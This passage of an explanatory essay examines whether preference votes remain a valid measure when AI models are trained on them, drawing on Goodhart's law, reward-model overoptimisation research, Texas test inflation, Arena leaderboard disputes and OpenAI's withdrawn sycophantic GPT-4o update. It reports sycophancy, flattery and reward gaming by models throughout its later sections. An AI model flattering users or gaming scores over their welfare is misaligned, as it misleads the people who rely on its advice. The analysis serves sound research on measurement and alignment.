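For the tenant, the most informative method would combine independent judgement with later endorsement. A housing adviser could compare the chatbot's answer with her inventory, tell her about the stain recorded there, and then ask what she thinks of the answer. Because the final judgement would still be hers, this method would avoid much of the charge of paternalism. She might say that she would have paid anyway to keep the peace, in which case the advice harmed her less than the £600 suggests.

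The charity could do this for a random sample of cases, because tenancy disputes leave documents that an adviser can check. It is harder with a conspiracy theory, because the user may reject the correction, and with a family quarrel, because the facts may not settle who should apologise.

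## Why a valid score can fail when models are optimised for it

The charity's adviser can find out whether tenants approve of advice that serves them well, but only for existing chatbots. Premise 5 requires the link between approval and benefit to still hold after developers train new models to raise the score. Economists and public officials faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they began to base decisions on numbers they had previously used only for description.

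### Two laws about targets

Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose whichever measure of money had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially those for the chosen measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published. Goodhart's law, in his words, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern restated it in 1997 in the better-known wording, "When a measure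 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Donald Campbell, who helped devise the multitrait–multimethod matrix, had made a similar point about government statistics. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). One of his examples was the share of crimes that American police departments solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These confessions made the figure a worse measure of police work and made sentencing less just.

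Neither law predicts when the collapse will come or how bad it will be. Two small calculations show that both depend on how the developer uses the score.

### Choosing among existing answers

The simplest way to optimise is to have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call *best-of-n* selection. Suppose that score and welfare both follow a normal distribution across the model's answers and correlate at 0.5. If both are in standard deviations from the average, the expected welfare from an answer with score s is:

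expected welfare = 0.5 × s

The best-scoring of 100 answers is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score. Its expected welfare is therefore 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The tenant gains half as much as the score suggests, but she does gain. Picking the best of 10,000 answers would raise the score to 3.85 and expected welfare to 1.93, and no amount of further selection would start to lower it. (Any one choice can still go wrong. The best-scoring of 100 answers is worse than average for her about 8% of the time.)

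The score does become less informative as selection gets stricter. Among the top 1% of answers by score, its correlation with welfare is only 0.18, because of the same range restriction that affected the experiment with plans. A developer who looked only at these answers might think the score had stopped working, even though it had been effective for selecting them.

### Changing how answers are made

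Training can also make a model write answers that it would never have written before. To see why this matters, suppose that an answer has two features. One is help, h, such as sound legal advice. The other is appeal, a, such as a confident tone. Voters reward both, but appeal makes the tenant slightly worse off, perhaps because she is less likely to check the deadline:

score = h + 2a

welfare = h − a

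Among the original model's answers, h and a vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. The score then has a variance of 9 + 4 = 13, welfare has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, and their covariance is 9 − 2 = 7. The correlation between score and welfare is therefore 7/√(13 × 10), or 0.61, which most validation studies would count as a success. Selecting answers by score also works well. The best-scoring of 100 answers has about 6.3 more units of help and 1.4 more units of appeal than average, so its expected welfare is 4.9 units higher.

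Now suppose training shifts all the model's answers in the direction that raises the score fastest. A unit of appeal adds twice as much to the score as a unit of help, so the shift adds twice as much appeal as help. A step of length 1 adds 0.447 to help and 0.894 to appeal, which raises the score by 2.24 and lowers welfare by 0.45.

The same correlation is compatible with both results because it depends on how much help and appeal vary among existing answers. Help has three times the standard deviation of appeal, so most high-scoring answers got their scores through help. But training can push appeal far beyond its usual range, and the harm from appeal was hard to see only because appeal had varied so little.

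In this example, the harm from appeal does not have to be large for training to lower welfare. If each unit of appeal lowered welfare by k units, selection would lower expected welfare only when k was above 4.5, but the training step would lower it whenever k was above 0.5. For any value in between, a study of existing answers would wrongly suggest that training was safe. If appeal had no effect on welfare, the training step would raise welfare by 0.45 and the score by 2.24, so the score would be inflated but users would not be harmed.

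The calculation assumes that training can add a unit of appeal as easily as a unit of help. If each were instead as easy to change as its existing variation suggests, help would be three times easier to change than appeal, and the fastest way to raise the score would also raise welfare. It's an open question which assumption better fits real models. Appeal may well be easier to change, because a confident tone suits almost any request, whereas a model has to learn legal deadlines country by country.

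### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The selection example showed *regressional* Goodhart. A score reflects both the goal and some error, so picking high scores also means picking favourable errors. This happens with any imperfect measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat, since a developer who knows the size of the error can lower expectations to match, as we did when we multiplied 2.5 by 0.5.

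In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation produces answers unlike any that people had studied, and the old relationship between score and welfare no longer holds. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from PRISM's short answers could still reward extra length in a 5,000-word answer. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, which makes the failure harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

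*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, as the training step did by raising appeal. It can happen even to a score that meets the causal condition for validity. In the example, better advice causes higher scores, but so does a confident tone, and training can raise scores through either.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A company that wants a high leaderboard rank has a similar incentive to game the score. A model might have one too, if it could work out what raters reward and prioritised that over the user.

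### When large errors are rare

Selection was safe in both calculations because normal distributions have thin tails, which means that very large errors almost never occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity of Goodhart's law depends critically on this tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that are related to the goal. They ask what happens to the goal when a developer accepts only answers above some score and keeps raising the bar:

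| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although its correlation with the score fades to zero |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous because enormous errors are less rare. If these errors are unrelated to a thin-tailed goal, the outcome is weak, because nearly all the highest scores come from error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where the outcome is strong because the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest.

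A change to the selection example shows how this can happen. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains some odd phrase that fools the scorer into giving it a score of 10, although the answer is only average for the tenant. The table shows her expected gain in standard deviations:

| Answers to choose from | Normal errors only | With the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
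| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 answers, at least one almost certainly has the fault, and a faulty answer always scores highest. If faulty answers were also harmful, the user's expected gain would become a loss. Yet the fault lowers the correlation between score and welfare across all answers only from 0.50 to 0.48, so an ordinary validation study would be very unlikely to reveal it.

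Nobody knows which of these cases best describes preference scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical research on how common heavy tails are. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong outcome is the plausible default and that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their first claim goes beyond the mathematics, which shows that the strong outcome is possible but not how likely it is. The second is more convincing. A developer who kept measuring tenants' outcomes could notice them getting worse, but deposits take months to recover, and by then the model may have millions of users.

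### Overoptimisation in experiments

The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before the people whose preferences it predicts stop liking the results. Human votes were too expensive, so they replaced them with the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

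The small reward models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted its gain, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original's. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly they erode. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

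Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger language model did not make overoptimisation worse. Gao and colleagues think gold scores fell mostly because of extremal Goodhart, as answers drifted away from those the reward models had learned from. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered their models too weak for it. They warned that the formulas might fail for more capable models.

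Too much optimisation can also make answers worse when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing this decline in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on recorded preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

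All these experiments used a model in place of the voters, so they showed a fall in simulated approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may also choose answers that only appear to give them what they want, and that their set-up leaves this out. Premise 5 has to hold despite both the gap between the reward model and the voters and the gap between the voters' choices and their welfare.

### How far to move from the original model

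The usual remedy is a penalty on KL divergence, and the example with help and appeal shows why it might work. KL divergence measures a change in a feature relative to how much that feature already varies, so a large shift in appeal, which varies little, produces a large divergence. If help and appeal are normally distributed, the best way to raise the score within a fixed limit on divergence is to add 9 units of help for every 2 of appeal. This is the same mix as in best-of-n selection, and it raises welfare.

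In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original than best-of-n selection did for similar gains. Penalising that distance did not improve the gold score available at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high score, a low penalty and low true reward. Such a model can behave normally almost all the time but produce a few answers with extremely high scores, which raise its average without moving it far from the original.

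Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the allowance should be. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, they find that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(ln M, K)

Moving further from the original model helps while K is below roughly ln M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further movement, and the developer risks optimising the reward model's mistakes. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 25%.

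Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data using a 70-billion-parameter model as the voter, requests from Arena users, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for M itself. These results clearly show diminishing returns but don't settle the exact shape of the curve. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

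Other remedies make the score harder to exploit. Developers can combine several reward models, so that an answer has to exploit errors in all of them. For best-of-n selection, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes selection rules that don't always take the top-scoring answer. Developers can also collect fresh votes on the trained model's answers and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the gold score, if each round behaved like the first.

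Collecting new votes and combining reward models help a developer predict voters more accurately, but they don't correct the voters' own mistakes. Limiting how far training can move the model reduces the effect of both prediction errors and voters' mistakes, but it also restricts real improvement.

### What medicine asks of a substitute

Medical researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, because the outcome they care about, such as death, takes years to observe. They have learned to be wary of surrogates. Doctors once prescribed encainide and flecainide partly because the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. In a randomised trial, patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo, according to the newsletter of Healthy Skepticism, a group that opposes misleading drug promotion.

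In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. *Informed decision-making* explains that, under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The treatment must therefore change the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The hardest condition to meet is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment she had does not help them predict her outcome.

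If training is the treatment, the votes are the surrogate and welfare is the outcome, the last condition becomes:

expected welfare given the score, after training = expected welfare given the score, before training

In the example with help and appeal, training badly breaks what psychometricians call measurement invariance. Before training, an answer that scored 2.24 above average had an expected welfare of 7/13 × 2.24, or 1.20. After the training step, the average answer has that same score, but its expected welfare is −0.45, which is 1.65 units lower.

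Repeating the validation study after training would not reveal this failure. Training shifted every answer by the same amount, so score and welfare still correlate at 0.61 among the new model's answers, as they did before.

Correlations across models, such as the one between French votes and scores on tests with right answers, have a similar weakness. The models differ in size, age and training data, so a developer can't infer from the correlation whether training one model to win more votes will make it more knowledgeable. To find out, the developer has to train the model, give the old version to some randomly chosen users and the new version to others, and compare what happens to the two groups.

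*Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better health but harms patients. It also warns that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criteria without a causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome, since something else may influence both. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes a newer approach, which adds the requirement that the treatment should affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Votes would fail this requirement if a developer corrected legal deadlines in a model's answers that voters never check, because tenants would benefit but the score wouldn't change.

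Prentice's standard may be too strict to require. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and a score that captured most of training's effect could still be useful. Medical statisticians therefore also look across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more tend to improve the outcome more. A developer could do the same with training runs. If larger gains in votes had come with larger gains in recovered deposits over ten runs, that would be decent evidence that the pattern would hold in an eleventh run of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it would hold in a run that pushed the score well beyond anything in the first ten.

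## What happened when tests and preference scores became targets

Schools faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to graduate from high school. Officials also used the results to judge teachers and principals and, in some cases, to set their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

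### Texas and the national test

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state's own test with Texas's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Nobody in Texas gained or lost anything by the national scores, and trained administrators, not the pupils' own teachers, gave the national test. The national assessment could therefore serve as an *audit measure*, a separate measure of the same construct that nobody is rewarded for raising.

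Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test. If the national gain reflects the real improvement in reading, roughly 60% to 70% of the state-test gain was *score inflation*, meaning a rise in scores that is not matched by a rise in the construct.

Pupils' reading improved slightly both in Texas and in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test between 1992 and 1996, well above the national improvement, but its gains on the state test were larger still. So real improvement and score inflation can occur together. It is less clear that the state test caused the improvement, because Texas did not fully introduce it until halfway through that period.

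Inflation also seems to have differed between groups. On the state test, the gap between white and black pupils shrank until it was about half the size of the gap on the national test, where it grew slightly. Officials who trusted the state test would have believed that they were reducing inequality. (Some strong pupils may have reached the top of the state test's scale, which would also make the gap look smaller.)

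Klein and colleagues made these statewide comparisons because of odd results from 20 Texas schools, where they had given three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in spring 1997. State mathematics scores correlated 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test among individual pupils, but 0.02 among school averages. School averages on the three other tests correlated 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. One possible reason is that some schools coached their pupils more than others, which would distort comparisons between schools more than comparisons between classmates.

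The 20 schools were not a representative sample, so this result is only suggestive. But anyone who had checked the state test by correlating pupils' scores would have found little wrong with it. The same problem arose in the invented example of help and appeal, where score and welfare correlated as well after training as before, even though training had made every answer worse for users.

### How coaching inflates a score

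Klein and colleagues did not establish why gains on the two tests diverged, but they considered narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. The tests covered somewhat different material, so some of the extra gain may have been real learning of the Texas curriculum.

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor of educational measurement, compares a test to a political poll because it samples a small part of what pupils should learn (*What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, interview with the education blogger Eduwonkette, 2008). Sampling causes little trouble until schools come under pressure to raise scores, which gives teachers a reason to concentrate on the sampled material and neglect the rest.

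Suppose a curriculum contains 100 skills, the test always covers the same 20, and pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones. Teachers then shift time from the untested skills to the tested ones, so pupils now master 80% of the tested skills and 45% of the rest. The test score rises from 50% to 80%, but mastery of the whole curriculum rises only from 50% to 52% (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 45). An audit test drawn from all 100 skills would show that 28 of the 30 points gained were inflation.

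Every question on the test in this example is worth teaching. Koretz stresses that scores can be inflated even when the questions are good, if people neglect other material that matters. The test must also be somewhat predictable. Texas wrote new questions every year, but they looked much like the old ones, which it published.

Replacing multiple-choice questions with more realistic tasks does not prevent score inflation either. Kentucky relied heavily on such tasks, yet Koretz says its scores showed some of the most serious inflation on record. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

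When a developer trains on votes, layout and tone are like the 20 tested skills, and the legal deadline in the tenant's letter is like one of the 80 untested skills.

### Coaching or cheating?

In 1987, a West Virginia doctor, John Cannell, discovered that every American state was reporting above-average results on commercial tests for elementary schools. Other researchers blamed high stakes, but Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax security inflated the scores, whatever the stakes. He says that all but one of the tests in Cannell's reports had no official consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. But many school districts ran the tests themselves, so staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time and use the same questions year after year.

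This is a good argument against the view that scores become inflated only when officials attach rewards and penalties to them, since school administrators' desire for good publicity was apparently enough to inflate them. The argument is weaker against Koretz's explanation of what happened in Texas, because Phelps relies mainly on tests from the 1980s. Klein and colleagues can't rule out cheating either, since Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils.

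The right remedy depends on the cause of the inflation. Sealed papers and outside invigilators would stop a teacher from leaking questions, but not from skipping the 80 untested skills. Likewise, Arena can discard fake votes, but a developer can still raise its model's score by learning what honest voters like. An audit measure can detect inflation from either cause.

### What 27 variants and 112% refer to

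Arena's users can ask anything, which should make it harder to coach for than a school test. It is still partly predictable. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 197,217 single-message conversations from Arena and found that removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Developers with more access to past prompts can therefore prepare better for future ones. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received under a third. (Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.)

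"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced to Meta 27 unreleased models that were on Arena's main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It found 16 more on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The study didn't have the private models' scores, so it couldn't measure how much Meta gained by testing so many.

The other number, 112%, comes from an experiment with a small Cohere model. Researchers trained one version without Arena data and another with 70% of its training examples from Arena. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%. This was not an increase in leaderboard score, because GPT-4o, rather than human voters, judged the contests on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site.

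Training on Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The version trained without Arena data scored 66.5%, and the version trained with the most Arena data scored 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, and it resembles the Texas results. But MMLU is a poor audit measure here, because Arena data could teach a model to handle open-ended requests better without teaching it new facts, and an exam would not measure that improvement.

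### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Ignoring ties, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. That is close to the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

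Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. As Arena pointed out in its reply, the 17-point gap is well within the margins of error, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have moved up the ranking by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

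The size of the usual advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

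Arena is right that new votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for real differences in appeal. If one of the 27 versions wins because it flatters people, it will keep winning among new voters, and more votes will only make its score more precise.

### Llama 4 and Arena's rules

*Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) reported that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena when it came out. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it released to the public. Arena later said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference".

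Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests that included the experimental version. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said that it experiments with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

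The difference in rank suggests that customising a model for voters can raise its rank by many places. It doesn't show how much of the higher score was inflation, because nobody compared how well the two versions helped people. The experimental version may have been more useful for conversation. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its score got a different model from the one voters had rated.

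Arena has since changed its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks a score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants such a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

These rules deal with lucky scores and models that the public cannot get. They don't include Singh and colleagues' main proposals, which were to publish every private result and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Developers may still test multiple variants in private.

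The Decoder reports that Arena's operators also defended private testing on principle, arguing that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is true if premise 5 holds and preferences still track benefit after developers have optimised for them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

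OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

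The company had several sources of evidence before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Dedicated sycophancy test in the release process | None |

Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style but did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

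The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The trial could not have served as an audit measure, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users favoured flattery in their ratings, they would have done so both during training and in the trial. Texas would have made the same mistake if it had checked its reading gains with another version of the state test.

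OpenAI's accounts do not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. They include no results for a version trained without it, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment. User feedback was also among the signals staff were monitoring when they recognised the problem. People may like a little flattery in a trial but still object when a model flatters them constantly.

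### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

OpenAI's explanation fits a popular theory that preference training makes models agreeable because people prefer agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then learns to imitate example answers in *supervised fine-tuning*, and then goes through preference training.

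They studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Another measured how often it sided with opinions the user had expressed, and a third how often it validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted their assumptions. The table shows the scores before and after preference training, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy:

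| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Every model scored at least 92% as high before preference training as it did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was 0.3 points.

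The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training on opinions, because a model that ignored the user's views would still agree with them about half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, Tülu 3's sycophancy rose from 34.8 points before preference training to 42.0 afterwards, so 83% of the later level was already there. OLMo 3's largest increase on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

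Yang and colleagues also looked inside each model for a pattern of activity that accompanied agreement with the user, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. On average, fine-tuning examples and preference data produced it to a similar degree, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Within the preference data, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. So the preference data favoured sycophancy, although training on it had little consistent effect on behaviour.

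### Whose preferences did these models learn?

These results are little evidence of how human votes affect a model, because the preference data in all three recipes came mainly from other models. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o rate the answers. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's pairs and added others in which they treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's. OLMo 3's developers also used pairs of large and small models' answers, along with model judges.

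Human preferences may instead have influenced these models during fine-tuning, because many of the example answers were written by larger models that had already gone through preference training. A small model might become sycophantic by imitating a large one that had learned sycophancy from human votes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot detect this influence.

They checked one collection of human preferences, which produced the internal pattern less strongly than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data. This counts slightly against the idea that human votes are the original source. A better test would be to train separate copies of one model on human votes, on model judgements and on no preferences, using fine-tuning examples that no preference-trained model had written.

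### Do human votes favour agreement?

Human votes do favour agreement, but not by much. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human choices. A model graded how strongly each answer agreed with what the user had claimed, and whether the claim deserved agreement. They then compared the preferred answers with the alternatives:

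| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out the equal cases, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which covers five countries and is meant to represent diverse values.

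Agreeing with a user is often right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that the preference for agreement was often strongest in such cases. When Arena users made correct factual claims, the more agreeable answer won 14.2 percentage points more often than it lost. But the margin was 23.4 points when they made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. For the same kind of mistaken claim, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The tenant's quarrel with her landlord could easily involve such claims, so a developer who used Arena votes would have reason to worry.

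The researchers trained a small Llama model using a judge's scores for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, rather than these votes. Some of the judge's instructions, which another model had written, equated these values with agreement. The supportiveness instructions, for instance, rewarded answers that "validate their views".

For each of 20 values, they compared a model that the judge rewarded for the value with one that it rewarded for the opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement grew steadily:

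| Training steps | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

This shows that optimisation can amplify a small bias in a judge, but not that it usually does, because the researchers picked values that seemed likely to produce sycophancy. When they tried 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also noticed that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in GPT-4o. A developer who tests a model without user profiles could therefore miss much of the problem.

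### Selecting answers with a preference model

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured answers that could distort a user's beliefs or take over her judgements and decisions. They built 360 conversations likely to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Then they used the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select among them.

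Stricter selection did not substantially change the share of these disempowering answers. This is more reassuring than the thumbs ratings from Claude's users, who gave above-average approval to conversations with the potential for such harm. A preference model trained by a developer for honesty and harmlessness may be safer to optimise than raw approval. But selecting answers with it did not substantially reduce the problem either, even though many of the conversations must have offered better answers to choose from.

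The test could have missed a real effect because the model that classified the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. The test also applied only mild optimisation, choosing the best of 32 answers. As the example of help and appeal showed, selection can be harmless even when training on the same score would make users worse off.

The evidence doesn't support blaming preference training for most sycophancy, at least in small open models. It also gives developers little reason to rely on preference training to fix it, and the GPT-4o update suggests that adding raw approval to the rewards can increase sycophancy.

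### Asking users after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for feedback in hindsight. When the tenant rates her letter immediately, a model can raise the rating by writing a better letter or by making her too hopeful about it. If she rates it after the landlord has replied, false hope no longer raises the rating and may lower it.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested this idea in 2025. Because real outcomes take time, they simulated what would happen after each answer and showed evaluators the result before asking for a rating. They tried the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on these ratings served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ratings.

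Such tasks have fairly clear outcomes, so the method may work less well for a family quarrel. A simulation can also repeat the model's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly uses fourteen days as the legal deadline, it may show the landlord paying on time. Real follow-up avoids this problem but takes months, and people who had a bad experience may not reply.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also recommend research on training with long-term outcomes. This should help with advice that users come to regret, but it would not help the tenant with the stained carpet, who never discovers her loss. Developers would also be optimising the later ratings, so a model could learn to persuade people that things had turned out well.

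### Keeping some outcomes out of training

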